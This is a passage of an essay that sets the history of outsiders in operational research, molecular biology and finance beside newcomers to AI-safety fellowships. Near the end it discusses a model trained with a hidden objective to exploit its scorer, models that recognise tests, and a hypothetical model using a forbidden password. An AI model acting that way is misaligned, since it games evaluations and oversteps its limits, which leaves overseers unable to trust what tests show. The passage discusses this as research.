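Entry programs mostly ask outsiders to work on someone else's question rather than bring their own, at least at first. SPAR listed 137 projects for the spring of 2026 under their mentors' names. One mentor wanted a "neural circuit breaker" that would detect signs of deception inside a model and stop it before it acted. Another wanted to know whether controls on explosives or the ingredients of illegal drugs offer lessons for screening orders of synthetic DNA, a question on which a lawyer or historian might have much to add. In both cases, the mentor wrote the question before choosing anyone to work on it.

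Garg drew on lists like this for the December 2026 survey of fellowships, after several months of applying for research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success. In Garg's experience, applying means reading page after page of mentors' projects. The survey's method makes sense only because mentors set so much of the agenda in advance. But a fellow may persuade a mentor to change or drop an advertised project, and the lists would not record this.

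MATS gives fellows some say in their projects, though how much varies by stream. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes applying to mentors first and then either proposing a project or agreeing on one with the mentor. In the stream run by OpenAI's safety researchers, most fellows work on something that fits a mentor's current research, according to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*.

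MATS calls its system a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose scholars, who often choose their own projects. For the winter of 2024–25, twelve advisers rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied and to offset the advisers' possible biases. A reader objected that outsiders could not check the chain from aggregate figures about anonymous advisers, and MATS later named ten of the twelve.

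So two layers of insiders have approved an outsider's supervisor before the outsider starts work on a question. This is sensible for a twelve-week project. Derman started with the bond options his employer gave him, and Feynman's group did the calculations the bomb designers needed. But the arrangement can't do much to correct an error that the advisers and mentors share.

GovAI, an AI policy research institute, gives newcomers more freedom. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), fellows work with a supervisor on a project "of their choice"; some extended their earlier work, while others moved into entirely new subjects. A policy question may need little equipment, so a fellow who picks a poor one mainly loses time. MATS residents will have similar freedom, but they must first convince MATS that their agenda is serious.

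### Computing, models and unpublished results

Money for computing has become fairly easy to get:

| Program | Length | Budget for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £2,500 or more in total |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $24,000 in total |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 | 4 months | About $15,000 a month |
| MATS Residency, 2027 | 6 to 24 months | No preset limit |

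Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* gives the figure for that London fellowship, and MATS gave the summer budget in its call for applications. cleverhack lists the winter allowance as $2,000 a week, so MATS doubled it between the two cohorts.

The Anthropic Fellows Program comes closest to putting newcomers inside a frontier lab, but it does not give them the access that employees have. In its pilot, which began in March 2025, Anthropic offered fellows project ideas, weekly meetings with a mentor and discussions over Slack. They worked outside the company's offices and used only public interfaces and open-source models. When it announced the pilot, Anthropic said it aimed for each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. Fellows in the cohorts that started in May and July 2026 still worked mainly with publicly available tools, in shared workspaces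 that mentors visited.

Despite these limits, more than 80 percent of the fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers, according to Anthropic. In one project, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues used a language model with a preference for owls to generate lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the same underlying model on the lists, it came to prefer owls too, although the lists contained no reference to owls. Another project produced open-source tools for tracing how a model arrives at its answers.

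The share of participants who publish doesn't measure how much the mentoring adds. The program accepts about 1.6 percent of its applicants, according to cleverhack, and many of those accepted would presumably have written papers anyway. Producing a paper is also easier than changing what other researchers do.

In one way, these fellows have better access than Blackett's scientists did. They can inspect every number inside an open model and repeat an experiment a thousand times, whereas nobody could rerun a convoy battle. But only the companies hold the records needed to answer some questions, such as how often a model misbehaves when customers use it, which safeguards have failed, or what a system does before its release. Anthropic's terms for the 2026 fellows do not guarantee access to these records. The companies have reasons to be careful, since customers expect privacy and rivals or criminals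 would like to steal a new model.

Fellows with mentors at these companies can ask for advice from people who have seen the records. Blackett's scientists read the combat reports themselves, so they could notice something no officer had thought to ask about. An alignment newcomer who wants to read the companies' records directly generally has to join the staff. Anthropic made full-time offers to more than 40 percent of the fellows in its earlier cohorts.

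## How soon newcomers learned whether they were right

Blackett's scientists could read the combat reports, but they still had to persuade officers who had spent their careers at sea or in the air. According to HistoryNet, few of the scientists had ever set foot on a ship or fired a gun. They won the officers over mainly with results that anyone could count. The general in charge of Anti-Aircraft Command complained, "They have stolen my magician," when Blackett left.

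People will believe an outsider with no reputation if a test of the outsider's claim gives a result soon, and gives the same result whoever runs it. Without such a test, they tend to go by reputation.

### Counting the right thing

A measure of effectiveness is a number, computed from field data, that shows how well an operation is achieving its purpose. The National Research Council thought the scientists' main contribution was very often to define a new measure of effectiveness.

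A badly chosen measure can mislead people. Early in the war, the British put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean to protect them. The gunners shot down the attacking plane only about 4 percent of the time, and others wanted the guns, so people argued for nearly a year over whether to keep them on the ships. Analysts then looked at what had happened to the ships and found that those that fired back were less than half as likely to sink, because gunfire spoiled the pilots' aim.

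For aircraft hunting submarines, the obvious measure is the number of sightings, but this depends on how long crews fly and how many submarines there are to find. Philip Morse and his colleague George Kimball allowed for both with the operational sweep rate:

*Q* = (*C* × *A*) / (*N* × *T*)

Here *C* is the number of contacts, *A* the area searched in square miles, *N* the average number of submarines in that area and *T* the hours flown. *Q* is the area of sea that one aircraft effectively searches in an hour.

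Suppose there are 13 U-boats in the 130,000 square miles of the Bay of Biscay, and crews make 60 sightings in 2,000 hours. There is one U-boat for every 10,000 square miles, so *Q* is 60 × 10,000 / 2,000, or 300 square miles an hour. The real rate in the Bay was about 300 in the first half of 1942 and again in the first half of 1943.

In theory, if a crew could see a surfaced U-boat 10 miles away on either side, an aircraft flying at 150 knots would sweep a strip 20 miles wide and cover 3,000 square miles an hour. In practice, crews managed a tenth of this. U-boats stayed underwater for much of the day, when most patrols flew, which could explain a fivefold shortfall. Tired lookouts may have accounted for the remaining factor of two. According to the Air Ministry history, one of Coastal Command's scientists toured the stations teaching crews to scan the sea systematically.

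Nobody knew *N* exactly, but the Admiralty could estimate it, partly by locating U-boats' radio transmissions. An estimate within a factor of three was good enough, because the scientists were looking for large gaps between theory and practice. They could also follow *Q* from month to month. It fell to about a fifth of its earlier value in late summer 1942, after the Germans fitted receivers that warned of aircraft radar, and recovered in 1943 when the British changed the radar's wavelength.

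Dividing sightings by hours flown could reverse a conclusion about where to send aircraft. In one region, crews made most of their sightings close to shore, but they also spent three quarters of their hours there. They spent less than 1 percent in the outermost zone, where each hour produced about ten times as many sightings. When commanders moved some patrols outward, the U-boats there became warier and the advantage shrank to about three to one.

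### Williams and the depth charges

The physicist E. J. Williams was one of the first people Blackett brought to Coastal Command. In 1941 he studied why its aircraft sank so few U-boats. He found that of 215 attacks, two had definitely sunk a U-boat and another 2½ percent probably had.

No airman could have worked out the reason from experience, because a crew might attack only one submarine in the whole war. "There was no such thing as an experienced antisubmarine air crew," Morse observed, according to HistoryNet. Someone had to compare all the crews' reports, which weren't always reliable. One American pilot told Morse's group that he hadn't thought anyone read them.

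The navy had set the depth charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, which it calculated was as deep as an average U-boat could dive between seeing the aircraft and the explosion. It assumed that the average U-boat was the right target. But a U-boat that had time to reach 100 feet also had time to turn, and the aircrew could only guess where it was. A U-boat on the surface was much easier to aim at, but the charges had a lethal radius of less than 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could not sink anything in the top 80 feet of water.

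In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams recommended dropping the depth charges closer together and setting them to explode at 25 feet, which would cover depths from about 6 to 44 feet. He expected the share of attacks that sank a U-boat to rise from 1 or 2 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. If all those sinkings came from the 40 percent of attacks on U-boats at or near the surface, between a quarter and a half of those attacks would have to succeed.

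A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out how many U-boats were near the surface, and Coastal Command's staff knew that these were the important targets, but the depth settings stayed the same. Williams had figures from real attacks. An Admiralty committee accepted his report in the summer of 1941, but the change took another year. The navy first chose a setting of 50 feet, though fuse errors could make the charges explode at 65, according to Lancaster University. Fuses that worked at 25 feet arrived in July 1942.

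The historian Colin Baxter (2021) gives these sinking rates:

| Period | Attacks that sank a U-boat | Changes by then |
|---|---|---|
| To May 1941 | 1% | None |
| Late 1942 | 7% | 25-foot setting; stronger explosive; paler camouflage |
| July–October 1943 | 30% | More bombing practice; U-boats fighting on the surface |
| End of the war | Over 45% | Low-level bombsight; better spacing of charges |

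The last two figures are for attacks on visible U-boats, while the first covers all attacks, so the table somewhat exaggerates the improvement.

Blackett later gave the credit to the depth setting. He recalled that captured U-boat crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive, when "we had only turned a depth-setting adjuster". Baxter replies that the crews were right, because Coastal Command had begun to receive charges filled with Torpex, an explosive about 50 percent more powerful underwater, in the same few months as the new fuses. Blackett had lobbied for Torpex himself, and accused the Air Ministry of keeping a scarce ingredient for its "big and beautiful bombs".

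A rough calculation helps separate the two. Coastal Command's scientists thought the force of an explosion fell roughly with the square of the distance. If so, 50 percent more power makes the lethal radius about 22 percent larger. The chance that a U-boat is inside the lethal sphere rises with the cube of the radius, so Torpex should have increased sinkings by about 80 percent, much less than the sevenfold rise from 1 percent to 7.

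The starting figure is uncertain, however, because it rests on two sinkings. If the probable sinkings were real, the early rate was about 3½ percent, and Torpex alone could explain nearly all of the rise. But historians now credit Coastal Command with only one U-boat before 1942, so few of the probable sinkings can have been real. The depth setting very likely helped a good deal, but probably less than the immediate fivefold improvement in HistoryNet's account of the American change from 75 feet to 25.

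Neither the setting nor Torpex can explain the rise after 1942, because crews already had both. Air Marshal Philip Joubert, who ran Coastal Command, had hoped for 20 percent and wanted a bigger bomb. His crews reported that they missed by only about 20 yards, and he believed them. The scientists thought the aim was much worse, and photographs showed that most charges landed about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. The command then made bombing practice much more rigorous. The scientists had opposed the bigger bomb, which sank one U-boat in 1943.

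The photographs let junior civilians win an argument with an air marshal about his own crews. The rising totals were a less exact test, and the scientists probably owed some of their reputation to improvements that chemists, instructors and German orders had helped cause. Despite that reputation, Joubert's successor, John Slessor, resisted the scientists' advice to move bombers to the Bay of Biscay and later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts", according to the Naval Submarine League.

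### A night, a trading day and one explosion

A phage worker could mix virus and bacteria in the afternoon, incubate the plates overnight and count the plaques in the morning. Geneticists who used fruit flies waited about ten days for a new generation, and those who used maize usually waited a year. A student on the three-week phage course could discover a mistake the next day and try again a dozen times.

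The count was also hard to dispute. By chance alone, a plaque count varies by roughly its square root, so a student who expects 120 plaques should nearly always get between 100 and 140. A count of 240 means something has gone wrong, probably with the dilution, whether a student or a professor did the experiment.

An overnight test can settle a question only if someone thinks to ask it. Delbrück doubted for years that phage could lie dormant in bacteria, but when André Lwoff tested the idea, he could get an answer quickly. He and a colleague watched single bacteria divide in tiny drops of liquid and checked the drops for phage. The bacteria passed the dormant virus to their descendants and released phage only when a cell occasionally burst.

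Banks value their traders' positions at market prices every evening. Suppose a model predicts that an option and the shares held to hedge it will together barely change in value when the share price moves by 1 percent. If the position loses $200,000 on such a day, someone will want an explanation by the next morning. A physicist can therefore earn trust through hedges that work, even without a degree in economics.

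Daily results are a poor test of rare disasters. A strategy that makes $10,000 on a normal day but loses $20 million on one day in 1,000 loses about $10,000 a day on average. Yet it has a 78 percent chance of avoiding the disaster in its first year of 250 trading days, and a 47 percent chance of avoiding it for three years. By then the bank may have promoted the person who designed the strategy and hired others to copy it. American share prices did fall by about a fifth in a single day, on 19 October 1987, and the credit models of the 2000s also looked sound until the rare bad case happened.

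The designers at Los Alamos, by contrast, could not test a bomb every day. For most of the project they had very little plutonium, so they tested parts of the bomb instead. Some groups fired explosives around dummy metal cores to see whether the cores collapsed evenly, and others measured how close small amounts of plutonium came to a chain reaction.

Such experiments can also mislead. A few days before the full test, a trial with a dummy core seemed to show that the implosion would fail. Kistiakowsky, whose explosives were in question, bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that it would work. Hans Bethe then checked the analysis and concluded that the measurement could not have distinguished a good implosion from a bad one.

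The physicists tested the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Two years of testing its parts had made them fairly confident that it would explode, but they still disagreed widely about how powerful it would be. Their guesses in a betting pool ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was around 20,000 tons. They never tested the simpler uranium bomb as a whole before the army dropped it on Hiroshima.

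### What alignment researchers can check

Some alignment experiments give results almost as quickly as a plaque count does. A researcher can test a model on thousands of benchmark questions in an afternoon. Anyone with an open model and some computing time can repeat a published experiment, such as the one in which a preference for owls passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth team failed; it could talk to the model but could not inspect its internal workings or training data.

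When researchers plant flaws in a model, they know the total and can work out what share an auditor found. The Admiralty could estimate the number of U-boats, the *N* in the sweep-rate formula, from their radio signals. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate how many faults an ordinary model has, so an auditor who finds three kinds of misbehaviour can't tell whether there were three to find or thirty. An outsider who finds a planted flaw has passed a fair test, whatever their degree is in. But the teams know there is something to find, and faults that develop by accident in ordinary training may be harder to recognise than deliberate ones.

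None of these methods can establish whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in use. As with the trading strategy, part of the problem is that a model could make no serious mistake in 1,000 test conversations and still have a true failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would fail in 3,000 of them. Even that limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

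A capable model can sometimes recognise a test, so its behaviour there may not match its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a company puts an old model and a new one through the same scenarios, and the share in which the model uses a password it was told not to use falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. The new model's outputs also mention more often that it is probably in a test. Because both things changed at once, as when the new fuses and Torpex arrived together, the company can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement would last outside the test.

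The remarks alone wouldn't prove that the new model can tell tests from real work, because it might have the same suspicion in most ordinary conversations. They also wouldn't prove that the suspicion made it behave better. A firmer answer would require records of what the models do for customers, which outsiders rarely see.

### Legible and illegible problems

If only some problems have quick tests, newcomers will tend to work on those. These problems are often also legible, meaning that company leaders can easily understand them. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, worries that solving only legible problems could lead companies to release AI systems sooner. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as crucially important issues that almost nobody is paying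 attention to.

Dai compares work on legible problems to capabilities research because both can leave less time for illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible has no such drawback, and Dai considers it almost as good as solving the problem.

The argument depends on leaders holding a system back until someone has solved its legible problems. Several readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai partly accepts this kind of worry, and suggests that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base their decisions on legible problems alone.

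Dai also restates an objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. The objection is that legible problems can be prerequisites for less legible ones, so people who want to align systems far more capable than themselves may first need to learn to align the models they have. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

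Christiano's point fits how most sciences began, by measuring something that stood in for what people wanted to know. Physicists used thermometers for two centuries before they agreed on what heat was. Luria and Delbrück counted surviving bacteria because they could not look at a gene.

This is a good reason to work on things that can be measured, but those scientists could eventually check their measurements against something else. After the war, analysts compared wartime estimates of U-boats sunk in the Bay of Biscay with better records and found the estimates too optimistic. For an AI system, a similar check may come only after its release.

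For some of the problems on Dai's list, nobody has even a rough measure. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research, and the risk that AI systems which coordinate very well will concentrate wealth and power. A philosopher or an economist might have more to contribute here than a programmer, but could not prove it quickly. They would have to persuade people by argument, which is hard for someone the field doesn't know.

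They could instead look for a number that shows others the problem. Before 1941, others could only partly see the problem with depth charges. The December 1939 paper had described it correctly, but the settings hadn't changed. Williams went through the reports and could tell the Admiralty that 215 attacks had sunk two U-boats.

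## What outsiders got wrong, and how much was their doing

Williams's advice on depth charges was sound, but some of the ideas other outsiders brought to their new fields turned out to be wrong. Some of these mistakes did little harm, while others contributed to a financial crisis and to the bombing of cities. Historians also doubt that outsiders deserve all the credit they usually get for the successes.

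### Delbrück's missing paradox

Max Delbrück went into biology hoping to find new laws of nature. He explained the reasoning, which he took from Niels Bohr, in *A Physicist Looks at Biology* (1949). Physicists had once expected to explain the light that atoms emit by working out how the parts of an atom vibrate. Then they learned that an atom consists of a nucleus and electrons, and under the old laws no such system could behave as atoms do. Quantum mechanics resolved the paradox, but it meant that an experimenter cannot know both an atom's energy state and the exact position of its electron, because measuring one spoils any knowledge of the other. Bohr called such pairs of descriptions complementary.

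Delbrück thought life might present a similar paradox. To predict a cell's behaviour from atomic physics, a scientist would need to know its structure down to the last atom. That would require a practically infinite number of identical cells, which nobody could have. Some features of life, perhaps even reproduction, might therefore never be derived from atomic physics, and biologists would need new concepts to describe them.

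He thought little of biochemistry, which seemed to treat the cell as "a sack full of enzymes". He considered tracing radioactive atoms into new phage particles, but could not see how this would reveal the way genes copy themselves.

Four years later, Watson and Crick's structure for DNA suggested how it could be copied. The base A on one strand pairs only with T on the other, and C only with G, so each strand fixes the sequence of its partner through ordinary chemistry. According to *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* when he won the Nobel Prize in 1969, biologists never met a paradox like the one in physics.

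The mistake did little harm because Delbrück expected the paradox to appear only after biologists had studied cells in far more detail. His hope of finding it gave him a reason to do careful experiments, and their results held whether or not he was right about physics. But his low opinion of biochemistry may have slowed his circle. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues, all with medical training, showed that DNA could carry a trait from one bacterium to another. Many phage workers took the idea seriously only after 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to show that what enters the bacterium from a phage is mostly DNA.

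### Three ways to get twenty

George Gamow, a physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, wrote to Watson and Crick in July 1953, soon after reading their paper. DNA is a string of four kinds of base, and a protein is a string of twenty kinds of amino acid. Gamow wanted to know how one string could determine the other. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, too few for twenty amino acids, and triplets give 64, which seemed far more than needed.

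Gamow proposed what became known as the diamond code. The double helix has diamond-shaped hollows along its groove, and he supposed that each kind of hollow fits one amino acid. Four bases surround a hollow, one above, one below and one on each side. The two at the sides are partners, so they must be either A with T or C with G. If it doesn't matter which way round the hollow is, there are two possibilities for the sides and ten for the top and bottom (four with the same base twice and six with two different bases), which makes twenty kinds of hollow.

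In *Overlapping triplet code*, the biologist Sydney Brenner recalled the feeling that "the magic number had been reached". Watson and Crick were less impressed. According to ChemistryViews' *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Watson objected that cells make proteins outside the nucleus, while the DNA is inside it. Crick noticed that, under the proposed code, a stretch of DNA would give the same protein read forwards or backwards.

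Gamow's list of twenty amino acids was also wrong. Searls (2010) notes in *The Roots of Bioinformatics* that it included some rare ones and left out some that belonged there. Gamow didn't know biochemistry, but its textbooks hardly ever mentioned that all living things use the same twenty, as Crick remarks in Science in the Classroom's *Can Crick crack the code?* Gamow's question led Watson and Crick to draw up the correct list.

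The decisive problem was that neighbouring hollows share bases. An overlapping code reads ACGTA as ACG, then CGT, then GTA, so four bases fix two neighbouring amino acids. There are only 256 sequences of four bases, but twenty amino acids can form 400 ordered pairs, so under such a code at least 144 pairs could never occur in a protein. As chemists sequenced real proteins, they found pairs that the diamond code ruled out.

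In 1957 Brenner ruled out every overlapping triplet code with a single argument. In such a code, each triplet shares two bases with the next, so only four triplets can follow any given one. If 13 different amino acids follow a certain amino acid in known proteins, that amino acid must therefore have at least four triplets of its own. Brenner added up these minimums and got more than the 64 triplets available.

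By then Gamow and Watson had founded the RNA Tie Club, which had one member for each of the twenty amino acids. Futility Closet's *RNA Tie Club* (2017) lists the physicists Richard Feynman and Edward Teller as members, but also several biochemists, so the club had insiders too. Gamow and one of the biochemists, Martynas Yčas, gave up overlapping triplets and supposed instead that the order of the three bases doesn't matter, in which case four kinds of base give exactly twenty combinations. They tested their ideas on a Los Alamos computer built for weapons research, in runs that took hundreds of hours.

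Crick and two colleagues found a third way to get twenty. A cell that reads a long string in threes has to start in the right place. They supposed that only some triplets have a meaning, and that a cell starting in the wrong place would read only meaningless ones. This rules out AAA, CCC, GGG and TTT, because a string such as AAAAAA reads the same from any starting point. The other 60 triplets form twenty groups of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. Only one triplet in each group can have a meaning, because repeating any of them, as in ACGACG, produces all three. Stegmann (2015), in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered*, reports that they counted 288 codes of this type.

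All three routes were wrong. The real code uses 61 triplets for the twenty amino acids and three to mark the end of a protein, and no simple counting argument gives twenty. Delbrück had said in a 1949 lecture that every living thing is a product of history, and warned that a physicist who finds a neat law in biology may have been fooled by natural selection.

In 1961 the biochemists Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, who did not belong to the club, found the first word of the code. Cells make proteins from RNA copies of their genes, and RNA has the base U where DNA has T. Nirenberg and Matthaei broke open bacteria to make an extract that could still produce protein, and added artificial RNA containing only U. Radioactive labels on the amino acids showed that the extract had strung together just one kind, phenylalanine. UUU therefore stands for phenylalanine, although in Crick's scheme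 it had to be meaningless. Biochemists worked out the rest of the code over the next few years. According to Stegmann, nobody had proposed the actual code before the experiments.

The science writer Carl Zimmer credits Gamow's wrong code with prompting others to find the right one. That is a fair account of Crick and Brenner, who used phage genetics in 1961 to show that cells read the code three bases at a time. It is less clearly true of Nirenberg, whose method came from biochemists' own work on cell extracts that make protein.

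### Who made molecular biology

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist who belonged to the RNA Tie Club, thought its theorists were amateurs. He had found that DNA contains equal amounts of the bases A and T, and of C and G. When he met Watson and Crick in 1952, Crick could not remember how the four bases differed chemically. Chargaff later described molecular biology as the practice of biochemistry without a licence.

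Chargaff had a point. Chemists supplied much of the knowledge that Watson, a biologist, and Crick, a former physicist, put together. They used Chargaff's ratios and the X-ray results of Rosalind Franklin, a physical chemist. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told them that the textbooks drew the bases in the wrong form. But Chargaff had known the ratios for years without seeing that the bases pair up.

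Some historians doubt that physics contributed as much to molecular biology as is usually claimed. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am argued that the Rockefeller Foundation had mostly paid to move the techniques of physics into biology. In her view this gave physical scientists authority over biology, while biologists with their own theoretical ideas, such as Joseph Needham in Cambridge, did not get the support they wanted. Evelyn Fox Keller argued in 1990 that physicists had brought molecular biology their prestige, language and confidence more than any particular skill.

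Several historians replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Robert Olby defended the foundation's record by citing its support for Linus Pauling and William Astbury, who studied the structure of large molecules. Keller is right that biologists needed no new physics, but her argument does not fit every case, since crystallographers' X-ray methods came from physics and Luria needed Delbrück's mathematics to interpret his experiments on bacteria.

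Much of the physicist-centred story comes from *Phage and The Origins of Molecular Biology*, a book for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. Its editors, Cairns, Stent and Watson (1966), describe the contributors as biologists whose careers Delbrück had strongly influenced, along with a few who had influenced him, so the book was bound to put him at the centre. Even so, its preface gives much of the credit for Cold Spring Harbor to an insider, the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec. He was a prominent fruit-fly geneticist who moved his own work to bacteria in the 1940s and found the money for others to do the same.

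### One number for a pool of loans

In the 1990s, David Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, was working for a Canadian bank and needed to estimate the chance that several companies would default on their debts. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace his solution to research on "broken heart" syndrome, in which one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying. A former colleague of Li's and two other researchers had modelled this with a copula, a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. Their model reduced the calculated value of a pension covering both spouses by about 5 percent. Li applied the same approach to companies by treating a default as a death.

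Banks used his method to value collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The creator of a CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells the income from them in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and pays the most interest. The top tranche loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so its value depends on how likely the loans are to default together.

In the simplest version of the model, company *i* has a score

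*xᵢ* = √*ρ* *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) *Zᵢ*

where *M* is the state of the economy, which affects every company, and *Zᵢ* is the company's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The company defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match its estimated chance of default. The correlation *ρ* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a very large pool contains equal loans, each with a 2 percent chance of default, and lenders recover nothing from those that fail. The expected loss is always 2 percent, but the correlation greatly changes how the losses fall.

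| Correlation | Chance of losing less than 1% of the pool | Chance of losing more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.004% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 77% | 2.5% |

A tranche that is safe until losses reach 20 percent is nearly 200 times more likely to lose money at a correlation of 0.3 than at 0.1. But nobody could measure the correlation well, because companies seldom default and rarely default together. The broken-heart researchers had an insurance company's records of couples, Li says in an interview (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018, *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome*). Li could borrow their method, but he had no comparable records of companies.

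A single correlation also can't describe loans that are nearly independent in good times but fail together in bad ones, and a bell-curve model underestimates how often many loans fail at once. Traders could see that something was wrong because they had to use a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool to match market prices. Li says his original version allowed a separate correlation for every pair of companies, and that he had not specifically advocated the bell-curve (Gaussian) copula. Traders disliked models with many parameters, and the single correlation became standard.

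After the financial crisis of 2007–08, Salmon (2009), in *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for helping to bring down the world's financial system. He wrote that bankers had trusted the formula and ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, found that the quants had not trusted it. Of the eight quants they interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the model, and all five knew of serious flaws. One agreed with people who called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

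The quants kept using the model because of how their banks worked. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the bank to count the whole profit in the first year, because that would raise that year's bonus. Auditors were much more likely to accept this if the valuation came from the model everyone else used. Risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trader had hedged properly. A quant who used a better model would have seemed reckless, and could have lost money for years while other banks still set prices with the old one.

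The most destructive losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and AIG $33 billion. Banks often built these outside the departments where the quants worked, and relied on credit-rating agencies to judge them. The agencies reused methods they had developed for company debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of loan, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The agencies also estimated default rates mostly from years when house prices were rising. Some bankers then wrote programs to find the highest-paying pools that would still get top ratings. Using the agencies' models this way helped to create a market full of bad mortgages that failed together, whereas using an actuary's model of widowhood doesn't affect when widows die.

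MacKenzie and Spears conclude that neither Li nor the formula by itself deserves the blame. Their interviews from before the crisis matter because quants had every reason to say afterwards that they had always had doubts. But the quants still bear some of the blame, since they used a model they distrusted to justify profits and bonuses. Li's team realised before the crisis that, if defaults continued to rise, some mortgage securities trading at nearly full price were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar. Li says this knowledge stayed within a small group.

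### Who started operational research

The historian David Edgerton says in an interview, The Santiago Boys' *David Edgerton*, that operational research began with scientific civil servants who were developing radio and weapons for the government. Academics such as Blackett, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the anatomist Solly Zuckerman formed a second group, and serving officers also took part. Edgerton disputes the popular story that brilliant professors taught science to officers who had relied on habit. The timeline in the INFORMS guide is consistent with his account. Until 1940 Blackett had only a loose connection with the radar work, through a committee on air defence led by the chemist Henry Tizard.

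Edgerton also explains why left-wing scientists liked to talk about operational research. Bernal, who was close to the Communist Party, thought the methods of operational research could help plan a socialist economy. After the war he and others said much less about scientists' more important wartime job, creating new weapons.

Another historian, William Thomas, examined what the scientists did in *The Heuristics of War* (2007) and *Rational Action* (2015). He argues that officers already had reasoned ways of developing and revising their tactics, and that the scientists were useful because they joined in this work. Two of the field's most famous successes support this. A 1939 paper had already pointed out how many U-boats were near the surface, and a naval engineer had analysed convoy defence in 1918, but the navy did not act on either until Williams and Blackett returned to the problems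 with new figures. The academics often get too much credit for inventing the field, but they do deserve a good deal for getting commanders to change tactics.

### The bombing of German cities

Scientists could also disagree over the same data. In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, a physicist who advised Winston Churchill, sent him a short paper on bombing German cities. Zuckerman and Bernal were then directing a survey of what German bombs had done to Hull and Birmingham. Cherwell used a figure from such studies that a ton of bombs made 100 to 200 people homeless. An average bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes, which Cherwell thought would break their spirit.

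Tizard accepted the arithmetic in Cherwell's paper but not the assumptions. He expected fewer bombers and much less accurate bombing, and thought the estimate of damage was five times too high. Blackett thought it was six times too high. According to C. P. Snow's *Science and Government* (1961), a survey after the war found that it was ten times too high. Snow admired Tizard and probably made Cherwell's paper seem more decisive than it was, since the government had already ordered the RAF to attack German cities a month before the paper.

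The scientists could disagree without misreading the data. The survey measured what bombs did to houses in English towns, but it could not establish how often British crews would find a German town at night, or how many bombers the factories would deliver. Each scientist had to estimate those numbers himself, and Blackett, who wanted more aircraft for the war against U-boats, had his own reasons to doubt the bombing plan. Cherwell had also used the survey to argue that bombing would break morale, but its final report, finished about a week after he wrote, found no sign that the raids had done so in either town.

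### Which mistakes are likeliest in alignment

These failures had three main causes, and some had more than one.

| Case | Wrong analogy | Neglected insider knowledge | Sound work misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delbrück's new laws | Cells and atoms | Biochemistry, to some extent | |
| Gamow's diamond code | Genes and ciphers | Amino acids; where cells make proteins | |
| Econophysicists' model of money | Money and energy | Production | |
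| Gaussian copula | Companies and married couples | | Bonuses and credit ratings |
| Cherwell's estimate | English and German raids | Findings on morale | The survey of Hull and Birmingham |

Of these mistakes, ignoring what insiders know is probably the least likely in alignment, because most entry programs give newcomers a mentor who can tell them what others have tried. Wrong analogies are harder to prevent, since a mentor may share them. For instance, if the Iliad course's contested argument about rational agents turns out to be a poor guide to real AI models, researchers may take a long time to find out, because they have no experiment as decisive as Nirenberg and Matthaei's.

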